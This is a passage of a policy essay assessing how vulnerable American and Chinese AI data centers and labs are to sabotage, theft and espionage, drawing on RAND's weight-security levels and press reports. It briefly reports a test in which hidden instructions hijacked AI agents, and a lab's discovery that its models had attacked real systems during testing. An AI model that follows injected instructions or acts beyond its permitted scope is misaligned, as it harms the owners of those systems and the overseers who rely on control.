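### Why a large data center is hard to hide

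The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps these sites, puts the biggest known one, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to release outdoors day and night.

An AI data center's power and cooling equipment is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch's analysts count and measure the fans, calculate how much heat they could remove, and use that to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. Where the analysts could check an estimate against another figure, such as a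 known number of chips, it came to between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national power as dependent on these physical resources. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. Their model combines cabinets of 32 chips into data centers, and data centers into a country's total computing power. Growth at any level uses up chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers. Shortages prompt investment, but it takes time to relieve them, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of electricity. A rival can slow that country by worsening any of these shortages.

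In the model, the two countries are symmetric, each building up its own resources and trying to degrade the other's, so it doesn't support the idea that one side is a softer target. Any difference would have to come from the numbers, which are mostly American. Clancy and Naugle used the eleven sites with complete figures in Epoch's open data from early 2026. In the table, an H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

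| Site | Power (MW) | Thousand H100 equivalents | Cost ($ billion) | Floor space (thousand sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Nebraska | 189 | 110 | 6.1 | 136 |
| Google, Oklahoma | 195 | 63 | 6.2 | 78 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 279 | 281 | 8.9 | 348 |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Texas | 295 | 255 | 8.0 | 316 |
| Amazon, Mississippi | 341 | 214 | 10.9 | 266 |
| Alibaba, Hebei (China) | 474 | 168 | 15.1 | 208 |
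| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 498 | 276 | 12.9 | 342 |
| Microsoft, Georgia | 506 | 437 | 13.8 | 541 |
| Google, Ohio | 543 | 235 | 17.3 | 292 |
| Meta, Ohio | 614 | 476 | 19.6 | 590 |
| Anthropic and Amazon, Indiana | 751 | 472 | 24.0 | 585 |

Clancy and Naugle also estimated that the Indiana site uses 458,110 liters of water, but they gave no unit of time. They multiplied power by 0.61 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the figure is liters per hour at full power.

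These estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2 is more than four times the 279 MW in the table. Clancy and Naugle calculated the floor space by assuming that every site has the same computing power per cabinet, so a site with weaker chips would need more room than the table shows.

Only one of the eleven sites is Chinese, which Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, doesn't mention. That site, Alibaba's, draws 474 MW, far more than the Texas site, but has about a third less computing power. One site is weak evidence, and Google's site in Oklahoma is even less efficient. But China does rely on less efficient chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's.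 To match an American lab, a Chinese lab using domestic chips therefore has to use more electricity and get rid of more heat, which makes its data centers harder to hide.

Small data centers are easier to conceal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might enforce an international AI agreement, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it omits Chinese sites. The same estimate puts 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and a data center of that size has a power demand much like that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 125 sites of 10 MW each, and they would need fast links if the lab wanted to train one model across all of them. A lab could hide a modest program by splitting it across small sites, but a leading program would struggle to stay hidden and still keep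 pace.

### What outsiders can find out

A company that builds a data center in the United States leaves a long public record. It normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators, and the application often includes blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Local governments put many of these documents online. Grid operators report large new requests for power, and companies publicize their projects. Musk has posted about his Memphis sites several times on X.

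These records still have gaps. Companies change their plans, and a permit for generators does not prove that anyone has installed chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

China publishes much less, but Epoch has followed one Chinese site in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land after an official ceremony. Satellite images later showed buildings going up, fans turning and cars parked outside. According to a September 2026 local government notice, another building had passed its completion checks. Epoch estimates that the site now has 170 MW for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

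Horinger's computing power is small by American standards. Epoch AI put it at 7 percent of Colossus 2's in a November report, summarized in its *AI data centers*. With Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2, the share is below 6 percent.

China is also developing larger sites, and the press has covered several. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai are building data centers of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more in the north and northwest. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that more than half of all planned Chinese capacity is there. Some developers let foreigners visit. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that SemiAnalysis staff visited a campus in Inner Mongolia in September 2026.

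Public maps still show few Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a map that began with 13 sites, all American. When the map had grown to 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, attributes the small number to what open sources can verify, not to how much China is building. The map now covers 99 sites. Epoch estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, so the map is missing a lot outside China too.

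A government planning retaliation would not depend on a public map of data centers. The United States and China both have spy satellites and can see anything a small research group can see in commercial images. Keeping permits secret therefore does little to protect a finished Chinese data center. It does more to hide a site that has not been built, because satellites cannot photograph plans, and it keeps building layouts from anyone without a good intelligence service.

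In both countries, it is harder to learn which company uses a building. American labs rent much of their computing power from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and Epoch AI notes that they often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in China whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses, and the Chinese campus that SemiAnalysis visited is for two unnamed internet companies. A government trying to set back one lab could therefore hit another company's computers.

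Americans can openly oppose new data centers, and many do. Clancy and Naugle warn that a hostile state could also stir up this opposition to delay a project or the power lines it needs. Beijing has less to fear from this tactic. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, an AFP report, notes that the authorities tightly control dissent, although the residents its reporters met were pleased with the jobs and the new road. Nationalizing an American lab would not remove this exposure, because a government data center would need the same land and power and would probably face many of the same objections.

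### Putting data centers underground

An owner who cannot hide a data center can try to harden it, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite the difficulty of burying data centers as one reason sabotage would remain possible. The cost of digging is probably not the main obstacle. Hall, the bunker developer, put the price of underground construction at roughly $2,000 per square foot. At that price, the 585,000 square feet that Clancy and Naugle estimate for the Indiana site would cost about $1.2 billion, or 5 percent of what the site has cost so far.

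Hall's price may leave out much of the electrical and cooling equipment that an AI data center needs. A more cautious estimate can use Epoch's cost model, which assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt of computers, of which $26 billion buys the computers and their network and $12 billion pays for the land, the building and its equipment. If building underground doubled the whole $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third, to $50 billion. AI companies could afford this, but they would get about a quarter less computing power for each dollar spent on new sites.

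Time is the harder constraint. Epoch found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, if building underground took 18 months longer, as Hall's estimates imply it could, the record would rise about sixfold during the delay. A lab might accept that delay for a backup site, but it is unlikely to do so for the site that trains its next model.

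Burying a data center would not hide it, because it would still have to release its heat. Rock also does not guarantee protection from the best-equipped militaries. In June 2025, American bombers attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, with conventional bombs designed for buried targets. Burial protects better against drones and saboteurs than against the United States, so it would help an American lab facing Iran more than a Chinese lab facing the United States.

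Some accounts describe Chinese data centers built into mountains, a few of them privately owned. If these accounts are right, private companies can harden their sites too, which would count against the idea that only state programs do so. But the leading Chinese AI sites that outsiders have described are above ground. AFP's reporters visited what they called Huawei's largest data center, in the hilly province of Guizhou, and found a complex of European-style buildings with a clock tower. Horinger and the Ulanqab site are visible in satellite images. A tunnel may suit a company that wants to store backup copies of its data, since storage gives off far less heat than AI chips.

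### Who can reach whom

A building that is easy to find is a soft target only for an attacker who can reach it and is willing to accept the consequences. Delaney points out that China may have no missile that can reach the American mainland and that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear.

If China fired a long-range missile at a data center in Texas, American radar operators could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear. China has long used missiles of that range to carry nuclear weapons, and the president would have minutes to decide how to respond. A strike meant to destroy computers could look like the start of a nuclear war. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to take that risk to delay an AI model unless they were already in a very serious war.

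The United States has more choices. Its bombers and its ship- and submarine-launched cruise missiles have carried conventional weapons in many wars, so an attack with them would not automatically look nuclear. Several of China's largest planned sites are in Inner Mongolia, hundreds of kilometers from the sea, but the Fordow raid showed that American bombers can fly from Missouri to the other side of the world and back. China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's were. A president would also be ordering an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which could mistake it for a nuclear strike because some American bombers can carry nuclear weapons.

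In an open exchange of military strikes, then, data centers on the American mainland are the harder ones to reach, which reverses the usual ranking. Ownership has nothing to do with this, because the Pacific Ocean and the American nuclear arsenal protect a private data center in Ohio as much as they would a government laboratory.

China could also attack without missiles. The former special forces operator whom the Harrises interviewed described an attack costing less than $20,000, which would not require a long-range missile. It would require people or equipment already inside the United States, and it would have to stay deniable, because an attack that Washington traced to Beijing could provoke the same response as an open one. Delaney's point therefore gives China a reason to prefer covert methods, which the openness of American society makes easier. Alternatively, China might develop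 a long-range missile that carries only conventional warheads and announce this publicly, but that would help only if Washington believed the announcement.

Distance also protects only the sites in Western companies' home countries. The companies run some data centers abroad that rivals can reach with ordinary missiles or drones, as the Iranian strikes in the Gulf showed in 2026.

### Chinese parts in the American grid

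A supplier can sometimes disrupt a data center without using a weapon. American and Chinese AI depend on different parts of the same supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. It rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and the two sides as level in AI models.

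Chinese companies also sell a lot of the equipment that brings electricity to American computers. Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026) describes China as dominant in grid batteries, industrial control systems and inverters, which convert the output of solar panels and batteries for the grid. Other Chinese products arrive indirectly. Jiang's *China quietly profits from US AI boom despite Washington’s tech curbs* reports a finding by the consulting firm Oxford Economics that China remains "enmeshed" in the Asian supply chains behind the American data center boom. Developers have planned or started roughly $2 trillion worth of American data center projects.

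This kind of dependence carries two risks. China could stop selling equipment, which would slow new construction and make repairs harder but would not affect equipment already working. More seriously, someone with hidden remote access to installed equipment could interfere with it whenever they chose. President Trump cited both risks on August 26, 2026, when he declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local utilities. In the order, he alleges that foreign equipment may contain digital backdoors and names AI and data centers among the reasons a disruption would now do more harm.

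The Trump administration's executive order on bulk power equipment blocks a transaction only after the Energy Department links the equipment to a country or company the order covers and finds a serious risk, such as sabotage, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The order bans nothing on its own, although Greig (2026) reported it as a ban in *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*. The order covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The department has until December 24, 2026 to publish the rules.

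The order also applies to equipment that utilities have already installed. According to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), the department could require a utility to isolate, replace or remove it. Emergency law lets the government regulate property in which a foreigner has an interest, but it is unclear whether that power covers equipment an American utility owns outright.

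A similar effort has already failed. Trump signed an earlier version in May 2020, and its main result was a December 2020 order against certain Chinese equipment serving critical defense sites. The Biden administration revoked the December order the following April and later let the emergency lapse. Even if the new rules survive, replacing equipment across the grid will take years, and the new order doesn't cover local distribution.

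An AI lab can do little about this because utilities choose most of the equipment. A government project connected to the same grid would depend on the same equipment. This weakness comes from decades of buying the cheapest equipment and has little to do with the labs' private ownership. Some American developers now generate power on site with gas turbines, but Epoch finds that almost all large sites eventually connect to the grid.

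### China's dependence on foreign chips

China is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of very fast memory chips placed beside an AI processor. AI chips can work only as fast as they can fetch data from this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

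The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It also estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The paper argues for export controls, but its estimate also shows how much Chinese labs would come to depend on American suppliers if Washington relaxed those controls.

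Software adds to the dependence because programmers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. Chinese officials seem to agree that the alternatives need improvement. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in May 2026 and called for domestic hardware and software to go from usable to easy to use, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

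Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which limits the value of export controls as a threat. China already suffers most of the harm they can do, so the United States can threaten only to tighten them. Cutting off new chips also leaves the old ones running, whereas a working backdoor in Chinese equipment, if one exists, could disrupt an American data center at once. The controls do their damage over years, by keeping Chinese labs short of the chips they would need to expand or to replace a lost data center.

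### Data centers in other countries

Chinese companies get around the chip shortage partly by renting chips, such as the Nvidia chips they have used in Malaysia. The online essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025 and estimates how many are available to rent. About 16 million remain after subtracting chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, and about 9 million after also subtracting what American labs have reserved. The 9 million is a rough ceiling on what Chinese companies could be renting, not an estimate of what they do rent.

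Rented computing is a poor target for either government. If the United States sabotaged a data center in Malaysia to slow a Chinese lab, it would damage the property of a friendly country and probably that of an American company or its customers. It doesn't need sabotage, because it can end the rental with a rule like the one the Commerce Department issued in November. A Chinese attack on the same building would also cut off China's own labs.

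Data centers that American companies use abroad for their own work are more exposed. Many are within range of a hostile state's ordinary missiles, and the local government may not defend them as it would its own refineries. An attacker might also expect a milder American response to a strike in the Gulf or Southeast Asia than to one in Ohio. Judging by Epoch's map, the largest American sites are still overwhelmingly at home, but companies short of electricity have good reason to build abroad. Each large site they move there loses some of the protection that distance and the fear of nuclear war provide on the mainland.

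## Networks, model weights and staff

Distance protects a data center in Ohio from Chinese missiles, but it doesn't protect the lab using that data center from hackers or dishonest employees. Most judgments about how well labs can stop such people use the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker a lab's defenses can probably stop, then listed the minimum measures a lab would need. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

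| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same thing on everyone | Two-step login, regular software updates, an established cloud provider | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
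| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, a program to detect disloyal insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | Eight |

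SL4 and SL5, the top two levels, differ mainly in how much the attacker wants the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, whereas SL5 covers the few that a state treats as its highest priority. A lab below SL4 is therefore vulnerable to operations that a capable state runs routinely.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed. According to RAND's summary, an amateur, for example, might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 percent chance. Those odds assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they overstate the danger to a better-protected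 lab.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND called its lists a rough guide and warned that deciding which level a real system meets is difficult and sometimes controversial, so two competent reviewers could grade the same lab differently.

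### What the levels leave out

RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It did not cover sabotage, which attacks a model's integrity by tampering with it or its availability by preventing its owner from using it. RAND listed both integrity and availability among the subjects that needed more work.

A low grade for protection against theft also suggests that a lab is vulnerable to sabotage, because an attacker who gets far enough into its systems to copy the weights can probably do damage there too. Guards, employee vetting, supplier checks and tight control over who can log in hinder both thieves and saboteurs.

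A high security level protects less against sabotage than against theft. A thief has to move terabytes of data out of the building unnoticed, and several of the most expensive measures, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, work by slowing this down. They don't hinder a saboteur, who doesn't need to take any data. A drone attack or a long power failure would stop work at an SL5 data center as surely as at an SL1 one.

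RAND's measures favor preventing theft over keeping spare copies, and they keep the weights on a small number of closely watched systems. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability and rules out any backup method for recovering encryption keys, so an owner who lost the keys would lose whatever they protected.

Sabotage can also be hidden. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, warns that corrupted weights would damage a model's performance and its users' trust. It describes a 2025 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that an attack on Nvidia's chips could distort the calculations used in training. Nobody is known to have used the weakness before the researchers found it. The essay recommends rerunning a small sample of a model's work on a separate, trusted computer and comparing the results. That would help a lab notice tampering,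 but it would not restore a training run that an attacker had already ruined.

### Where American labs stand

A Financial Times investigation published on December 4, 2026, put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. In it, Anne Neuberger called for stricter requirements. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate answer from either company, according to Daily Sabah.

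Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, went further on the record, telling the newspaper that the two labs "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Delaney also works there, so Rosen's judgment is not entirely independent of the other writing on this subject.

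If the grade is right, both labs can stop most criminals but not a state like China. The grade is an estimate of how well their defenses would hold, not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

Anthropic's own admission is better evidence than the anonymous grade, because a company gains little by exaggerating its weaknesses. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the security appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic protects its weights under a standard called ASL-3, which is part of the company's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The standard is meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but it does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack with newly discovered flaws.

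Anthropic added that no leading AI developer meets that higher bar, though it can only estimate its competitors' defenses. The appendix lists ten protections, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out the caveats to six of them in the public version.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. That month the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It put the standard into effect eight days later, with more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its rewritten 2026 policy requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic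 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy names RAND's SL4 as the level to aim for, in effect recommending to everyone a level that Anthropic had not reached.

Google and OpenAI have also described their security goals, though in less detail. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels as targets for models that develop certain dangerous abilities. It recommended them for the whole industry, arguing that one company's extra security does society little good if others don't match it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see sensitive projects, moved some technology onto offline computers and blocked most outside connections by default. None of this shows what security level either company has reached, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said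 the labs' actual levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".

Security has improved since the first complaints. In May 2024 RAND named seven urgent measures, such as cutting the number of people with access and limiting the systems that hold weights. None was widely used, although RAND thought labs could adopt them all within a year. Anthropic's protections now include several of them. Harris and Harris found that most American labs had tightened their security somewhat between early 2024 and early 2025, but not enough to stay ahead of Chinese intelligence.

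Staying at SL3 may also get harder. Anthropic expects new computing capacity to come from suppliers whose security varies, and it expects AI to help attackers faster than it helps defenders. It also thinks that as labs close the easier ways of copying a model, thieves will have more reason to steal the weights. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies threatened current encryption, which gives foreign intelligence services another reason to seek the labs' secrets.

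### Why labs stop short of SL4

Stricter security would slow research, because researchers improve a model by running experiments on it, and every approval, isolated network and restricted file delays that work. RAND wrote that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought so small a number was impractical or unjustified. Rosen told the Financial Times that stricter measures would slow model improvement and carry a real economic cost.

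A lab also has to sell its models, which customers reach over the internet. RAND judged that ordinary commercial products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible for the time being and thought labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for that level, calls for rules that allow fast research and that labs can update as technology changes. Its existence suggests that SL5 is now an engineering problem rather than a distant goal, though a draft standard does not by itself make a lab secure.

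Some insiders suspect that the labs don't try hard enough to secure their systems. A former OpenAI researcher, who said he was guessing, told Harris and Harris that executives expected at most "a slap on the wrist" for bad security and feared losing the race more.

Google's argument about matching competitors applies better to theft than to sabotage. If one lab guards a dangerous model and another lets a similar one leak, the world is no safer. But a lab that protects itself against sabotage keeps working while its less careful competitors are stalled, so it benefits whatever they do. Companies therefore have a stronger selfish reason to prepare for sabotage than for theft. They may not have acted on it because they still think state sabotage of an AI lab is unlikely, while a six-month delay to the next model would lose them customers immediately.

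A government-run program with no customers to serve would have an advantage here, since it could disconnect its most sensitive computers. Doing so would still slow its research, and a government in a race might also decide not to accept the delay.

### Know-how and copying by customers

Besides stealing the weights, a rival could catch up with a lab by stealing its techniques for training a good model, which are held in source code, documents and researchers' memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the earlier method to this know-how, finds 44 ways to steal it and sets out five protection levels of its own. A spy might need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Know-how is also harder to confine than a file of weights, because researchers carry it with them when they leave work.

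Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. According to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to people linked to Alibaba, and called this the largest illicit distillation campaign it had faced. Both the count and the attribution come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba.

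Distillation has little bearing on sabotage, because the copied lab keeps working as before. But it means that even well-defended weights would not preserve a lab's lead. A rival that can learn from a lab's product also has less reason to risk a break-in, and perhaps less reason to destroy the lab.

### The evidence on Chinese labs

The best-known security lapse at a Chinese lab came in January 2025, just as DeepSeek became famous. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for other systems. DeepSeek closed the gap soon after Wiz reported it.

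Controlling access to sensitive data is one of RAND's SL1 measures, so for that database DeepSeek fell below the lowest level. But the incident is nearly two years old and involved one system at a company that had suddenly gained millions of users. Wiz did not report finding model weights in the database. Grading DeepSeek on that evidence would be as wrong as grading Anthropic on a single mistake by one of its suppliers.

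In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said rumors of enormous losses were seriously exaggerated, though it had a clear interest in saying so. This is one of the few publicly documented cases of someone deliberately damaging an AI lab's training work, and it happened at a Chinese company. The accused was a junior insider, the kind of person SL3 is meant to stop.

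Later assessments have mostly looked at Chinese models rather than Chinese labs. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack AI agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as the American agents it tested. This result matters to people who use DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't show how well DeepSeek protects its own servers.

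No public assessment places DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese lab on RAND's scale, and the ratings for American labs are rough. The claim that Chinese labs are better protected therefore has no comparable ratings behind it. American labs look weak partly because former employees, reporters, outside reviewers and the companies themselves have described their weaknesses. Chinese labs might be stronger or weaker, and outsiders would hear nothing in either case. Intelligence agencies may know more.

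The scale also fits many Chinese labs poorly. RAND excludes models whose owners have published the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so a poor grade for protection against theft would matter less to them. Their unreleased models, training runs and computers would still be worth sabotaging, and there is no public measurement for these either.

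A Chinese lab's relations with its own government make any security grade harder to interpret. RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic organizations. Chinese law already lets the state demand the weights. Officials with access to a lab may also help keep American spies out, but their access gives the lab more entry points to guard.

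### Hiring, publishing and travel

Harris and Harris report that a large share of the leading researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses family and financial ties, including those of some US citizens, to obtain information. Officials could pressure a researcher through a relative in China, but having a relative there isn't evidence that they have done so or that the researcher gave in.

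Public profiles make researchers easier to find. *America's Endangered AI* describes Chinese and Russian approaches that begin with a LinkedIn message or a supposedly chance meeting at a conference. Some of these relationships led to marriage and children while the agent kept passing secrets home. The essay also cites the Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with taking more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies.

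The evidence on how often this succeeds at AI labs is thin. Insiders told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and the Harrises concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Neither claim has public proof. RAND counted only one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The two models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, both ended up on the open internet, and a spy agency that wanted a model for itself would probably not put it there. *America's Endangered AI* cites a catalog of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft from 1995 to 2024, but the catalog covers all industries and lists only successes, so it can't show how many attempts failed.

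China restricts its researchers much more tightly. Around the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain bargaining power. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Later that month The Information, a technology news site, reported the passport restrictions at DeepSeek and said the government was screening the company's potential investors.

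Vetting investors is one of RAND's SL4 measures, so DeepSeek may have been ahead of the American labs there. Keeping staff in China also makes it harder for a foreign agency to meet them, recruit them or hire them away. DeepSeek was private when officials imposed these restrictions, so they don't depend on state ownership. They are evidence that a closed society and a watchful government matter, but not that public ownership does.

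Travel limits do not stop hackers, who can work remotely, or insiders such as the ByteDance intern. Chinese labs also publish a great deal, and DeepSeek's technical reports name their authors, so outsiders can learn who works there.

### Executives as targets

Intelligence services can also try to reach a company's secrets through its chief executive. In November 2026, press reports alleged that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, through a personal relationship. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe company secrets or national security information had been compromised. China denied the allegation.

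*Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, urges caution. It accepts that Chinese agencies have long sought foreign technology and that investigators should look into the case. But it points out that an attempted intelligence operation does not prove that anyone transferred technology or broke export rules, and it warns that people may use an unresolved case to support policies they already favored.

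Nvidia is a chipmaker rather than an AI lab, so even a proven operation against Huang would be weak evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's security. It would still support Anthropic's recommendation to extend insider protection to the chief executive, who can overrule ordinary controls and is often not covered by them.

Some threats to executives are physical. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to a federal complaint, he had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then told security staff that he meant to burn the offices and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying a jug of kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. The allegations had not been proven in court when they became public.

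Nothing suggests that a foreign state was involved. The case is relevant because one person working alone could apparently find out where many of the industry's leaders lived. RAND calls for proactive protection of executives and other people who handle sensitive material only at SL5, so a lab could meet SL4 without it. A state that wanted to slow an American lab could exploit the same exposure, but killing American executives would bring a far harsher response than damaging their computers. Harassment or blackmail would be more likely.

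### What openness gives in return

Openness helps the labs as well as spies. If a large share of the best researchers at American labs are foreign, as the Harrises say, excluding them for security would slow those labs more directly than most acts of sabotage. Hannas and Chang make the same point about the whole industry, arguing that too strong a reaction can weaken what the policy was meant to protect. China's travel limits also have drawbacks, since researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad and may be harder to recruit.

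Outsiders also find weaknesses that insiders miss. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had been using models without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no weights. Wiz likewise alerted DeepSeek to a weakness, which shows that a closed society can benefit from foreign scrutiny when its systems are online.

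One lab's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began checking old test records for cases in which its models had attacked real systems, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found an incident from April that had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, argued in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incident. A state-run program would be less likely to hear about a competitor's mistake, and no legislator would write to it publicly.

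This advantage has limits. The contractors' access had been open for several weeks before the tip arrived, and the test incident took months to surface. Scrutiny this slow can expose a spy who hopes to stay in place for years, and it can lead labs to fix problems before anyone exploits them, but it does much less against a saboteur who needs only an afternoon. Publishing a weakness can also inform attackers, which is presumably why Anthropic blacked out some of its caveats.

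## Whether state control protects a program

Governments have lost secrets and machines from some of their most closely guarded programs, even though they can protect a program in ways no company can. People who call Western labs soft targets assume that these protections make a state-run program hard to hit. Open labs have the advantage of outside scrutiny, which helps them find their weaknesses.

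### What a government can add

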